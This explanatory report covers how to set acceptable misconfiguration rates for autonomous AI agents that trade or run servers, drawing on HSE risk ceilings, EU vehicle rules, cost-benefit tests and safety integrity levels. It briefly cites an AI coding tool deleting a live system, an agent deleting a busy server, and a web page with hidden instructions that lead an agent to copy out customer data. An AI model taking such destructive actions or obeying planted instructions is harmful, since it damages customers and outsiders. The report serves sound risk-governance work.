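# Setting Acceptable Misconfiguration Rates for Autonomous Agents Whose Failures Harm Others

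## What a misconfiguration is and how it comes to harm other people

An autonomous agent is a software system that acts without a person approving each step. It may place orders on an exchange, move money, or create and delete servers in a data centre. Many of the newest agents run on a large language model, a program that generates text, some of which becomes instructions to other software. Before an agent starts work, people or other programs configure it: they choose its permissions, spending limits, instructions and software version. Sometimes they get one of these wrong. The mistake may harm the organisation that runs the agent, called its deployer, as well as people who have never heard of the agent. A regulator or deployer therefore has to decide how often such mistakes may happen. To do this, they first need a definition precise enough that two people counting the same errors would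 reach the same number.

A misconfiguration is a setting, permission, limit, instruction or deployed version that differs from what the responsible party intended or from what a stated safety rule requires. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, has similar definitions in its *misconfiguration* entry. One covers any "incorrect or suboptimal" configuration that may lead to vulnerabilities, which is too broad for measuring a rate because almost any setting could be better. Another covers a setting that violates a configuration policy or permits unintended behaviour affecting security. This is more useful for counting because each setting can be compared with a written rule or with what someone intended.

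Many parts of a language-model agent can be misconfigured. In *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, Srivastava (2026) argues that evaluators should assess the "configured system", meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data sources, memory and safeguards. Some of this configuration is written in ordinary English. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes the instruction files that coding agents load at the start of a session and keep in context while they work. Omitting a "not" from such a file is a misconfiguration, just as misplacing a decimal point in a numerical setting is.

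### Telling it apart from other failures

The same agent can do the same damage for quite different reasons.

| What went wrong | An agent that trades | An agent that administers cloud servers |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | An operator means to cap orders at 1,000 shares and types 100,000 | An engineer means to grant the right to read files and also grants the right to delete them |
| Bad judgement by the model | With the right cap, the agent treats a rumour as fact and sells at a loss | With the right permissions, the agent deletes a busy server that it has classed as idle |
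| Software bug | The order program turns a sale into a purchase | The deletion tool ignores its own name filter |
| Attack | Someone plants false news in the agent's feed to set off sales | A web page carries hidden instructions to copy out customer data |
| Risky setting chosen on purpose | The firm raises the cap to 100,000, knowing the danger | The firm drops human review of deletions to save time |

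The bottom row depends on which rules apply. A deliberate cap of 100,000 shares is a business decision if no rule limits order size, but a misconfiguration if a safety rule sets a lower cap, whatever the firm intended.

Anyone who uses counts from research should check how each study classifies bugs. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of bugs in language-model agents, separates configuration bugs from bugs in prompts, in the parsing of the model's output and in the model itself. But a wrong instruction in a prompt is also a misconfiguration under the definition above, so counting only the study's configuration bugs would underestimate the number of misconfigurations.

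Misconfigurations and bugs look alike from the outside. In *Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2013) observed that both cause crashes, hangs and silent failures, yet many developers take a much less active role in dealing with misconfigurations. Calling a failure a misconfiguration rather than a bug affects who gets blamed, so companies have a reason to argue about the label.

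In December 2025, a cost-tracking service of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, failed in one region. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which relays a Financial Times report, describes a 13-hour outage and AI tools that had operator-level permissions and no mandatory peer review. Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, "not AI", and that any developer tool could have had the same problem. Both accounts can be true. If the role carried wider permissions than anyone intended, that was a misconfiguration, while the choice to delete was the model's judgement and the lack of a second reviewer was a missing safeguard. On Amazon's account, the event counts as a misconfiguration even if an AI tool made the deletion. A larger AWS outage two months earlier does not count, because Amazon blamed it on a bug in its automation software,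 according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

### Why outsiders need a tighter limit than the deployer would choose

A third party is someone harmed by an agent's failure who did not configure the agent, deploy it or agree to the risk. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's server with requests. The company can see the traffic but cannot tell whose agent sent it. The effects of a purchasing agent can spread further. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the effects of a single order on the vendor's accounts, a rival's revenue and, if the goods are safety-critical, the risk to workers.

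These are shared-risk settings, in which one party's failure harms others or several parties' failures harm the same people. A single firm can easily miss the combined harm. Suppose a hundred firms trade on an exchange and each holds its agents to one harmful event in ten years. Each firm can call that a decent record, but together they expose everyone on the exchange to an average of ten events a year. Interactions between agents can increase the risk further. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that individually safe agents may be unsafe together, even when a single organisation controls them all.

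Misconfigurations can also persist because outsiders bear most of the losses. Suppose a wrong setting costs the deployer $10,000 and outsiders $90,000, and a second check on every change would prevent one such error a year at a cost of $30,000. The check would prevent $100,000 in losses, but only $10,000 of that would be the deployer's. A deployer that counts only its own losses therefore skips the check, and the errors continue.

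In the economic model from *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a firm's spending on checking its agents depends on the share of the harm it has to pay for, and falls to the lowest feasible level as that share nears zero. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), by the Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee, finds that firms whose failures spread to one another spend too little on prevention, and that the shortfall grows with how far a failure can spread. Both results are theoretical, and Nagaraj and Lee call their numbers illustrative.

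Deployers can lose large sums through their own mistakes. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty deployment. The risk of such losses gives deployers a reason to take some care, but the reason is weaker when the injuries fall on someone else. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insured parties are typically more careless about harm to others than about harm to themselves, because an accident to oneself hurts in ways that a payout does not repair. The incentive is weaker still when an agent is hard to trace, since no one can recover damages from an unknown operator. The error rate that suits a deployer therefore tends to be higher than the acceptable rate.

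### The harm equation

Most wrong settings hurt nobody. To do harm, an error has to occur, be of a dangerous kind, and get past whatever safeguards stand in its way. So:

harmful events per year = configuration opportunities per year × misconfiguration rate × chance that the error is dangerous × chance that the barriers miss it

or, in symbols,

**H = N × m × d × b**

A configuration opportunity is an occasion when a person or program makes or changes a setting. N is the number of these opportunities, and the misconfiguration rate m is the share of them that produce a wrong setting.

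The factor d separates errors that merely stop the system from errors that leave a hazard uncontrolled. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of each from open-source projects. In one, a wrong file path in the configuration produced a "file not found" error. In the other, a wrong run setting made the agent's pipeline execute several times and repeat its calls to outside tools, which would make somebody pay more than once if one of those tools sent payments.

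The last factor, b, covers barriers, which are safeguards outside the agent, such as a hard order limit at the broker. Each factor applies only to the errors left over from the one before. A filter that catches 99% of all typing mistakes may catch far fewer of the dangerous ones, and b depends only on how often it catches those.

Safety engineers already do this arithmetic for human error. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, gives the example of a fuel depot where staff must open the right valves to send petrol from a ship to a tank with room for it. Chambers, a scientist at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, supposes that they line up the wrong tank once in 200 opportunities. At 50 deliveries a year, that makes 0.005 × 50 = 0.25 wrong line-ups a year, or one every four years. A barrier that fails one time in ten would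 reduce this to 0.025 overflows a year, or one every forty years. Chambers warns against reusing these figures elsewhere. The paper's main argument is that a tank can overflow for several reasons, including a stuck gauge or a miscalculation of the free space, so an analyst who calculates the risk from only the worst of them will ask for too little protection. For an agent, this means working out H for each kind of misconfiguration and adding up the results.

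Here is an invented deployer with 100 agents. Between them the agents go through 20,000 setting changes a year. One change in 200 is wrong, one wrong setting in ten is dangerous, and the barriers miss one dangerous error in 20:

H = 20,000 × 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5

That is 100 misconfigurations a year, ten of them dangerous, and one harmful event every two years. Halving any of the four factors halves H, so the deployer can get the same improvement from more careful configuration or from a better barrier. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, similarly distinguish the model from the controls around it, and think organisations tend to spend too much on improving the model and too little on oversight. Their equation multiplies the chance of failure by the chance that a failure causes harm and by the average severity. They assume that the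 chance of failure stays the same however much the deployer automates. Srivastava later dropped that assumption in *R-BED*. Dropping it seems right for agents, since a new tool or permission can bring new ways to fail.

### Severity

H counts events, so a minute's delay and a pension fund's bankruptcy each add one to it. Severity has to be accounted for separately.

Nagaraj and Lee consider the size of the harm, how much of it someone can undo, and the "blast radius", meaning how many accounts, records or systems the action can reach. They calculate the recoverable share by multiplying the chance of noticing the problem in time by the chance of then repairing it. If the deployer notices 80% of the time and can then repair half of those cases, the recoverable share is 40%, and 60% of the harm remains. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how agents act under risk, also covers how defenceless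 the affected party is and how many other systems depend on the damaged one.

When severity has a natural unit, multiplying it by H gives the expected harm per year. If each event locks 300 customers out of their accounts for a day, the invented deployer causes 0.5 × 300 = 150 customer-days of lockout a year. An event that happens once a century and locks out 15,000 customers for a day also averages 150, but few regulators would treat the two alike, so frequency and severity need to be shown separately. Some harms, such as damage to public trust, have no natural unit, and Srivastava assesses them separately instead of including them in the multiplication.

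### The choice of unit

"One error in 200" and "one error in 365,000" can describe the same year of the same system. Suppose the 100 agents run round the clock and each takes 1,000 actions a day. Their 100 misconfigurations then look like this:

| Unit | Number in the year | Misconfigurations per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-year | 100 | 1 |
| Configuration opportunity | 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Operating hour | 876,000 | 1 in 8,760 |
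| Action | 36.5 million | 1 in 365,000 |

A seller would probably advertise the per-action figure because it looks the lowest. But that figure halves if the agents take twice as many actions with the same number of wrong settings. The per-configuration figure can also mislead, because a deployer who splits one change into ten trivial ones will seem more careful. It is still the right unit for m, since it measures the process that produces the errors. The harm to outsiders, however, depends on the yearly total. If the fleet doubles and m stays the same, they suffer twice as many harmful events, so a limit on the rate needs to come with a figure for volume.

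A per-action rate makes more sense for bad judgement, where each step brings a new chance to go wrong. If each of T steps has a chance h of a harmful action, Nagaraj and Lee give the probability of at least one as 1 − (1 − h)^T. With h at one in 10,000, that is 0.5% over 50 steps and 9.5% over 1,000. They describe the growth as faster than proportional, but their formula makes it slightly slower than proportional. A wrong setting doesn't bring a new chance of error at each step, because it stays wrong until somebody changes it.

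### How long an error lasts

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* has a case in which an agent placed forty orders before anyone looked, and it treats this repetition as what separates an agent's error from a clerk's. Exposure therefore depends on time as well as on the number of errors:

average number of wrong settings in force = rate of new errors × average time until someone finds and corrects them

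If the deployer corrects each of the 100 misconfigurations in five minutes, wrong settings are in force for 500 minutes of the year, a little over eight hours. If each lasts thirty days, the total is 3,000 days, so on average about eight wrong settings are in force at any moment. A single agent takes three or four actions under a wrong setting that lasts five minutes and 30,000 under one that lasts thirty days.

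Both deployers have a misconfiguration rate of one in 200, but the exposure differs by a factor of 8,640. To match the quick deployer without detecting misconfigurations faster, the slow one would have to cut its rate to about one in 1.7 million, and faster detection will usually be cheaper.

Detection has to be counted only once in the calculation. A check that stops an error before it hurts anyone lowers b, while one that cuts short a harm already under way lowers severity. Chambers makes the same distinction, calling the first kind protection layers and the second mitigation layers.

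For some actions, five minutes is no better than thirty days. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transfers, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible, and an agent can finish any of them in seconds. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if review cannot intercept an irreversible action, no amount of spending on detection or recovery will bring its risk within the limit. Only a control that makes the action impossible can bring the risk within the limit, such as a payment account with a fixed ceiling or a role with no right to delete.

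## How much risk to other people counts as acceptable

The harm equation estimates how many harmful events an agent will cause in a year, but someone still has to decide how many are too many. An acceptance criterion is the stated maximum risk at which an activity may go ahead. Safety regulators mainly set it by fixing a ceiling, comparing a new system with the one it would replace, or weighing the cost of each further safeguard against the harm it would prevent. All three methods come from industries that can kill people, such as nuclear power, chemicals and transport. They need some adapting for agents that trade or run servers, which mostly threaten money, data and services.

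### Ceilings on the risk to one person

The best-known ceilings come from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). It first set out its views on tolerable risk in February 1988, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 2001 HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* applied the same approach to hazards in general.

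The framework sorts risks into three regions. In the top region, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. In the bottom region, a risk is "broadly acceptable", about as small as the risks people ignore in daily life. In between, people will tolerate a risk for some benefit, provided that whoever creates it keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. This legal duty also applies in the bottom region, although inspectors rarely ask for further reductions there.

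| Risk per year | Figure | What the figure marks |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a particular worker | 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable above this |
| Death of a particular member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable above this |
| Death of either | 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable below this |
| One accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 | Intolerable above this |
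| Death of a resident of proposed housing near a chemical plant | 10 in 1,000,000 | The regulator advises against building above this |

The ceiling for the public is ten times stricter than the ceiling for workers, and it applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". A power station supplies electricity to the people who live near it, but an agent that trades for its owner's profit may not benefit the people it harms, so a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 seems lenient for such an agent.

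To apply a ceiling to an agent, the regulator has to get from harmful events to the risk for one person:

individual risk per year = H × chance that one event kills that person

Suppose an agent schedules home oxygen deliveries for 2,000 patients, and each harmful event has a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing any particular patient. Keeping every patient's annual risk of death within 1 in 10,000 allows H = 0.2, or one harmful event every five years. Each event kills one patient on average, so a deployer just inside that ceiling would kill about one patient every five years. A ceiling of one in a million would allow one event every 500 years.

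Few people would call that safe, and HSE does not treat the ceilings as targets. It set them with the activities whose risks are hardest to control in mind, and says they "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate among British construction workers was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of the workers' limit. Most of the pressure to reduce risk comes from the ALARP duty, which applies below the ceilings.

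The average risk can also be low while some people face a high one. In the late 1990s the average yearly risk of death from gas across Britain's population was 1 in 1.51 million, below the broadly acceptable level. HSE still took enforcement action, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, at much higher risk than everyone else. Its assessments therefore use a hypothetical person in a fixed position relative to the hazard, such as the person most exposed to it. For a payment agent, that might be a customer whose entire savings are in one account.

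The housing figure in the table is a tenth of the public ceiling. HSE can be stricter there because refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs little compared with making an existing neighbourhood safer. An agent not yet deployed is in much the same position as those houses, so a regulator could reasonably demand more of it than of one that people already depend on.

Railway engineers derive a ceiling differently, from what is known as minimum endogenous mortality. The European railway standard EN 50126 starts from the age group least likely to die, children of about five to fifteen, and puts their yearly risk of death from technological causes at 2 in 10,000. It assumes that a person encounters about twenty technical systems, so a new system may add no more than a twentieth of that risk, or 1 in 100,000. The starting figure is too high for modern Britain, where HSE's statistics for 1999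 put the death rate of children aged 5 to 14 at about 1.3 in 10,000 from all causes, including illness. A twentieth of that would be 0.65 in 100,000.

Dividing by twenty is the useful part of the rule. Agents that each stay within a limit can together expose the same person to far more risk than that limit, like the hundred firms on one exchange. A regulator that expects this has to divide the ceiling among the agents.

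### Accidents that harm many people at once

A yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 to each of a million people could mean ten separate deaths a year. It could also mean one disaster a century that kills a thousand. To tell these apart, regulators draw a frequency-number curve, or FN-curve, which plots how often accidents kill N or more people:

F(N) = the sum of the yearly frequencies of all accidents that kill at least N people

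Suppose a site has two possible accidents, one that kills 10 people once in 1,000 years and one that kills 60 once in 10,000 years. Both count towards F(10), which is 0.0011 a year. Only the larger accident counts towards F(50), which is 0.0001 a year, half the table's limit of 1 in 5,000.

The table gives a limit for 50 deaths only. To extend it to other numbers, an analyst can draw a line through that point:

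F(N) ≤ (1/5,000) × (50/N)^a

With a = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare, so one that kills 500 may happen once in 50,000 years. With a = 2, it may happen only once in 500,000 years, which gives extra weight to disasters. The steeper line is also more lenient below 50 deaths. The site in the example narrowly breaks the limit for ten deaths when a = 1 and passes easily when a = 2. Choosing a is therefore a value judgement about how much worse one large disaster is than many small accidents.

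The 1 in 5,000 figure is also a value judgement. It goes back to a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk to people living nearby, and ministers decided that, after some improvements, it was just tolerable. HSE warns that the resulting criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, so applying it to software would be a stretch.

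The curve itself carries over, because N can count any kind of victim. The deployer that locks out 300 customers every two years and the one that locks out 15,000 once a century cause the same average harm, but their curves are very different. The first has F(300) = 0.5 and F(15,000) = 0, and the second has 0.01 for both. A regulator that worries about mass lockouts can set a strict limit at 15,000 and a looser one at 300.

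The British limit applies to each site separately. A regulator of agents would have to decide whether its curve covers one deployer or the whole market.

### Comparison with an existing system

When a machine takes over work that people already do, a regulator can ask whether it is more dangerous than they were. In symbols:

r(new) ≤ k × r(old)

Here r is the rate of harm. With k = 1 the new system has to be at least as safe as the old one, and with a smaller k it has to be safer.

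The fullest example is the EU's law on driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It defines an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk, for occupants and other road users together, that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Paragraph 7.1.1 of Annex II leaves manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria, but they must take account of accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art in technology, each "where available". A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10^-7 fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, for bringing such vehicles to market. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk.

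Those provisions are still in force. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* changed three articles and Annex III and added an annex on automated valet parking, but left Annex II as it was. The new annex is stricter. It limits a self-parking car to 30 km/h and requires it to avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its path, and the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. Such an absolute rule is realistic for a slow car in a car park, and may be just as realistic for an agent with a narrow job and few permissions.

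The number of deaths at a rate of 10^-7 per hour depends on the total hours of operation. A thousand driverless taxis that each run 5,000 hours a year would kill one person every two years on average, and a hundred thousand would kill 50 people a year. A passenger who spends 500 hours a year in them would face an annual risk of death of at most 1 in 20,000, which is half the British ceiling for the public and fifty times the broadly acceptable level.

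Guidance from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, traces the figure to aggregated EU accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*). In principle, the calculation divides the number of deaths by the hours the vehicles were in use. But the guidance omits the arithmetic, so readers cannot check which years it covers or how the hours were estimated.

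Ciuffo and colleagues concede that the figure does not reflect competent and careful drivers or state-of-the-art technology, although the regulation calls for manufacturers to consider both. Aggregate data mix good drivers with bad ones, and data on fatal crashes are worse because the people involved are not typical of careful drivers. As an invented example, suppose reckless drivers account for 10% of driving hours and 40% of deaths. Everyone else then accounts for 60% of deaths in 90% of the hours, which is two-thirds of the average rate. A machine that only matched the average would be 50% more dangerous than those drivers. The guidance suggests that manufacturers compensate for the weak data by setting a more ambitious threshold, but does not give one.

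It also advises comparing each vehicle with others that do the same job, such as a driverless taxi with taxis, a shuttle with buses, and a freight vehicle with trucks. Where good data do not exist, manufacturers may use expert judgement instead. The manufacturer also chooses the comparison, which gives it some room to choose a flattering one.

A more serious problem for third parties is that the EU definition adds passengers and other road users together. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would kill 30 occupants and 60 pedestrians. The cars would pass because the total falls from 100 to 90, even though 50% more pedestrians would die. Another clause of Annex II forbids ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside, but it concerns how the car responds in an emergency. A rule meant to protect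 people outside the vehicle should also require a separate comparison of pedestrian deaths, which this clause does not.

Agents that do office work are harder to compare with human staff. If an agent misdirects the same share of payments as the staff did but makes ten times as many payments, it harms about ten times as many people and still passes a comparison per payment. The regulator would have to compare yearly totals as well. Many offices have no record of how often their staff made mistakes, so the regulator would have nothing to compare the agent with.

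In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a yardstick because, they argue, AI systems fail in ways "distinctly and unpredictably different" from human ones. They would use ordinary safety engineering to judge a system by the harm its failures can do, whether or not it replaces a person. This is a good reason not to rely on comparison with human performance alone, but the comparison still makes sense as a minimum requirement, since a deployer whose agent harms more outsiders than its staff did would find that hard to justify.

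### Weighing the cost of another safeguard

An agent can stay under a risk ceiling and outperform the people it replaced while its deployer ignores a cheap safeguard that would prevent further harm. Cost-benefit balancing is meant to address this. In Britain the legal test dates from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, Edwards v. National Coal Board, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. The owner of a hazard must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out the precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them.

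This is more demanding than an ordinary cost-benefit test, in which a company could reject any safeguard that cost a pound more than it saved. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's position from the files of Britain's pipeline operators' association, puts the test as a formula. A safeguard is not worth having if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor", DF. In terms of the harm equation, the deployer should buy a safeguard if

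C ≤ DF × ΔH × S

where C is its yearly cost, ΔH is the number of harmful events it prevents each year, and S is the average harm per event in money.

HSE has no formula for the disproportion factor and decides case by case, allowing a higher factor for higher risks. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that date from the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

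The invented deployer from the previous section has agents that cause 0.5 harmful events a year. Suppose each event costs outsiders $400,000, and the deployer can add three safeguards, each of which halves the number of remaining events.

| Safeguard | Harmful events per year | Harm prevented per year | Cost per year | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit on order size | 0.5 → 0.25 | $100,000 | $40,000 | 0.4 |
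| Second reviewer for every change | 0.25 → 0.125 | $50,000 | $90,000 | 1.8 |
| Rehearsal of every change on a copy of the live system | 0.125 → 0.0625 | $25,000 | $150,000 | 6 |

The deployer buys only the order limit at a DF of 1, adds the reviewer at 2, and buys all three safeguards at 10. A deployer that ignored harm to outsiders would buy none. The benefits get smaller down the table because each safeguard has less harm left to prevent, so the result depends on the sequence in which the analyst considers the safeguards.

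Under HSE's rules, a company subtracts from the cost of a safeguard whatever the safeguard saves it in accident losses. If the second reviewer also spared the deployer $20,000 a year in losses, the net cost would be $70,000 and the ratio would be 1.4. The company may not count the price of a deluxe version when a standard one would do, and it may not argue that it cannot afford the safeguard.

The least certain number is usually the harm per event. At $1 million per event, the reviewer's ratio falls to 0.72, so even a company with a DF of 1 should pay for the reviewer. At $100,000, the ratio rises to 7.2. HSE expects companies to vary their assumptions like this, especially when they use the analysis to argue against a safeguard.

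When the harm is death, the calculation requires a monetary value for preventing it. In 2001 HSE used about £1 million for each death prevented, and twice that for deaths from cancer. The £1 million figure means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, not that a particular person's life is worth £1 million.

The method adds up costs and benefits without regard to who bears them, which is a weakness when the people harmed never agreed to the risk. Suppose that an agent costs strangers $1 million a year, and that each remaining safeguard would cost its owner $20 million. Even with a DF of 10, the owner may carry on while the strangers keep losing money. HSE notes that a criterion of this type sets no upper limit on risk, so HSE normally applies the method only to risks already below the ceiling. A company also may not use a cost-benefit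 analysis as its only argument, or to justify falling short of established good practice. Agents are too new to have much established practice, so the calculation will probably matter more for them than for chemical plants.

### Financial harm has no agreed ceiling

The British figures cover only deaths, and no accepted equivalent exists for lost savings or a frozen account. A deployer whose agents handle money can do a cost-benefit calculation or a comparison, but it has no accepted upper limit to start from.

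The ceilings can be converted into money, but the resulting expected losses don't show how severe a single loss could be. At £1 million per death prevented, a 1 in 10,000 risk corresponds to an expected loss of £100 a year, and a one in a million risk to £1. A certain loss of £100 has the same expected value as a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £100,000, but most people would hardly be troubled by losing £100, while losing £100,000 could force somebody out of their home.

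Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis, distinguished two ways of adding up harm. Khlaaf and Myers West illustrate them with his example of disability. Simple addition treats one person disabled for a year as equal to 365 people disabled for a day each, but if each further day does more harm than the one before, the single person's year is worse. Financial losses seem to add up in this second way, since losing the last thousand pounds hurts more than losing the first. A financial ceiling should therefore limit the chance of a severe loss to one person and leave small losses to the cost-benefit calculation.

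A regulator could start by defining a severe loss, for example more than a month's income that the victim does not get back within thirty days. It could then cap the yearly chance of such a loss for the most exposed person. If the harm falls evenly on all customers, each one's risk is:

H × number of customers harmed per event ÷ total number of customers

Suppose the invented deployer has 100,000 customers and each harmful event causes 300 of them a severe loss. With H at 0.5, each customer's risk is 0.0015 a year, or 1 in 667. A cap of 1 in 1,000 would require H to be no higher than 0.33, which the hard limit on order size achieves. If the deployer had only 10,000 customers, each customer's annual risk would be 1 in 67. H would have to fall to 0.033 to meet the same cap, and the three safeguards together do not reduce it that far. The deployer would have to find a way to harm fewer people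 per event or stop using the agent.

The 1 in 1,000 here is only an illustration, and no one can calculate the right number. Regulators did not calculate their ceilings on the risk of death either. HSE describes the boundaries between its regions as the outcome of deliberation and negotiation that reflect the values of the people involved.

A deployer can repay a financial loss, unlike a death. If the regulator made deployers hold a fund that repaid victims within days, fewer losses would count as severe and the cap would be easier to meet. Quick repayment doesn't undo all the harm, since a person whose account is empty when rent is due may suffer long afterwards.

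### Whether AI should have numerical limits at all

Most AI developers that publish safety thresholds define them by what a model can do, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call these capability thresholds and contrast them with risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm directly. In one of their examples, the chance that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points, but they give no values for X and Y.

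Their main argument for risk thresholds is that these address harm to society directly, whereas a capability is only a stand-in for that harm. Measuring risks in a common unit also lets a company spend consistently on different dangers. A company that has written down its limit in advance will also find it harder to call an estimate acceptable after seeing it. Other industries already set limits this way. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

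Koessler and colleagues also list reasons not to rely too heavily on risk thresholds: AI risks are hard to estimate, a general-purpose technology has a huge range of uses, there is a temptation to produce low estimates, and choosing a number involves hard moral trade-offs. They conclude that for now risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, mainly by helping companies choose capability thresholds. If estimates improve, risk thresholds can carry more weight in decisions.

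The objection about estimates is much weaker for misconfigurations. Koessler and colleagues are mostly concerned with rare catastrophes that have no track record, whereas wrong settings are common and appear in logs, so a deployer can count them. The share that are dangerous and the share that get past the barriers are harder to measure, and the very worst outcomes may be as hard to predict as any other catastrophe. But a numerical limit is workable today for ordinary errors.

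Deployers still have a reason to produce low estimates. The invented deployer could claim that its barriers miss one dangerous error in 200 when they really miss one in 20, which would lower its estimate of H from 0.5 to 0.05 with no change to the system. The reliability of a limit therefore depends on the quality of the evidence that a deployer has to provide for each factor.

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, want elected representatives, regulators and the public to set risk thresholds for AI, and they object to AI companies choosing their own. Starr held that in a democracy an engineer's job ends with estimating the risk, and they argue that AI developers have gone beyond that by also deciding how much risk other people should bear. They also criticise promises with no number attached, such as not causing a "large-scale catastrophe". Starr, by contrast, proposed a limit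 for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people exposed, the same as the British ceiling for the public.

Their paper is about military and other safety-critical uses, but one of its points applies widely. They argue that nobody can assess the safety of an AI system apart from a particular use. If so, a single permitted error rate for "AI agents" would make little sense, while a rate for agents that pay pensions or place orders on a stock exchange could be meaningful.

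The two papers agree that regulators have the best claim to set the limits, but they differ over what companies should do in the meantime. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds now, while Khlaaf and Myers West fear that company thresholds will replace public ones. That worry is serious when failures harm third parties, because a deployer that sets its own limit has reason to choose a loose one. Publishing the limit at least lets outsiders check and dispute it. But the deployer should not be able to use it as a defence when its agent harms someone who had no part in choosing that limit.

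## Safety integrity levels: turning tolerable risk into a failure target

A regulator that has decided how many harmful events a year it will tolerate still has to tell engineers how reliable each safeguard must be. Industries with dangerous machinery do this with a procedure from IEC 61508, a standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. The procedure assigns each safeguard a safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. Each level has a target failure range and a set of required development methods. According to Ladkin (2008), the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses the standard to judge whether a safety-critical system has reduced risk as low as reasonably practicable.

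IEC 61508 came out of an argument about whether to trust software. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university text, describes how engineers used to build emergency shutdown systems from simple electrical relays. When programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many doubted that they were fit for the job, because software was harder to inspect, its faults could stay hidden for a long time, and each update might add new ones. The standard set out the conditions under which industry could use software in these systems.

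The grade applies to a single safety function, not to the whole system. A safety function is a specific protective action, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It is a barrier in the harm equation, so a SIL limits b, the chance that a barrier misses a dangerous error.

### From tolerable harm to a grade

The oxygen-delivery agent from the previous section shows how the procedure works.

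1. The analyst identifies the hazard. Here a wrong setting makes the agent leave a patient off the delivery schedule, and the patient runs out of oxygen.
2. The regulator sets the tolerable frequency. Keeping each patient's yearly risk of death within one in a million allows 0.002 harmful events a year, or one in 500 years.
3. The analyst estimates how often the hazard arises. Suppose the agent has a dangerous misconfiguration 0.5 times a year.
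4. The deployer assigns the necessary risk reduction to barriers. The frequency has to fall by a factor of 0.5 ÷ 0.002 = 250. Suppose one barrier does all of this: a separate program that compares each day's schedule with the patients' prescriptions and adds any missing delivery.
5. The analyst reads off the SIL. The barrier may fail on 0.002 ÷ 0.5 = 0.004 of the occasions when it has to act, or 0.4%. SIL 2 covers failure rates from 0.1% to 1%, so the barrier needs SIL 2.

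Engineers call each occasion when a barrier has to act a demand, and the permitted 0.4% is its probability of failure on demand (PFD). IEC's own explanation, which a maker of industrial controls reproduces in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level*, gives the formula:

hazard rate = demand rate × PFD

This is the harm equation with its first three factors, N × m × d, combined into the demand rate. The PFD is b.

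The deployer should specify the 0.4% target as well as the grade, because SIL 2 also includes barriers that fail on 0.9% of demands. Such a barrier would allow 0.0045 harmful events a year, more than twice the limit.

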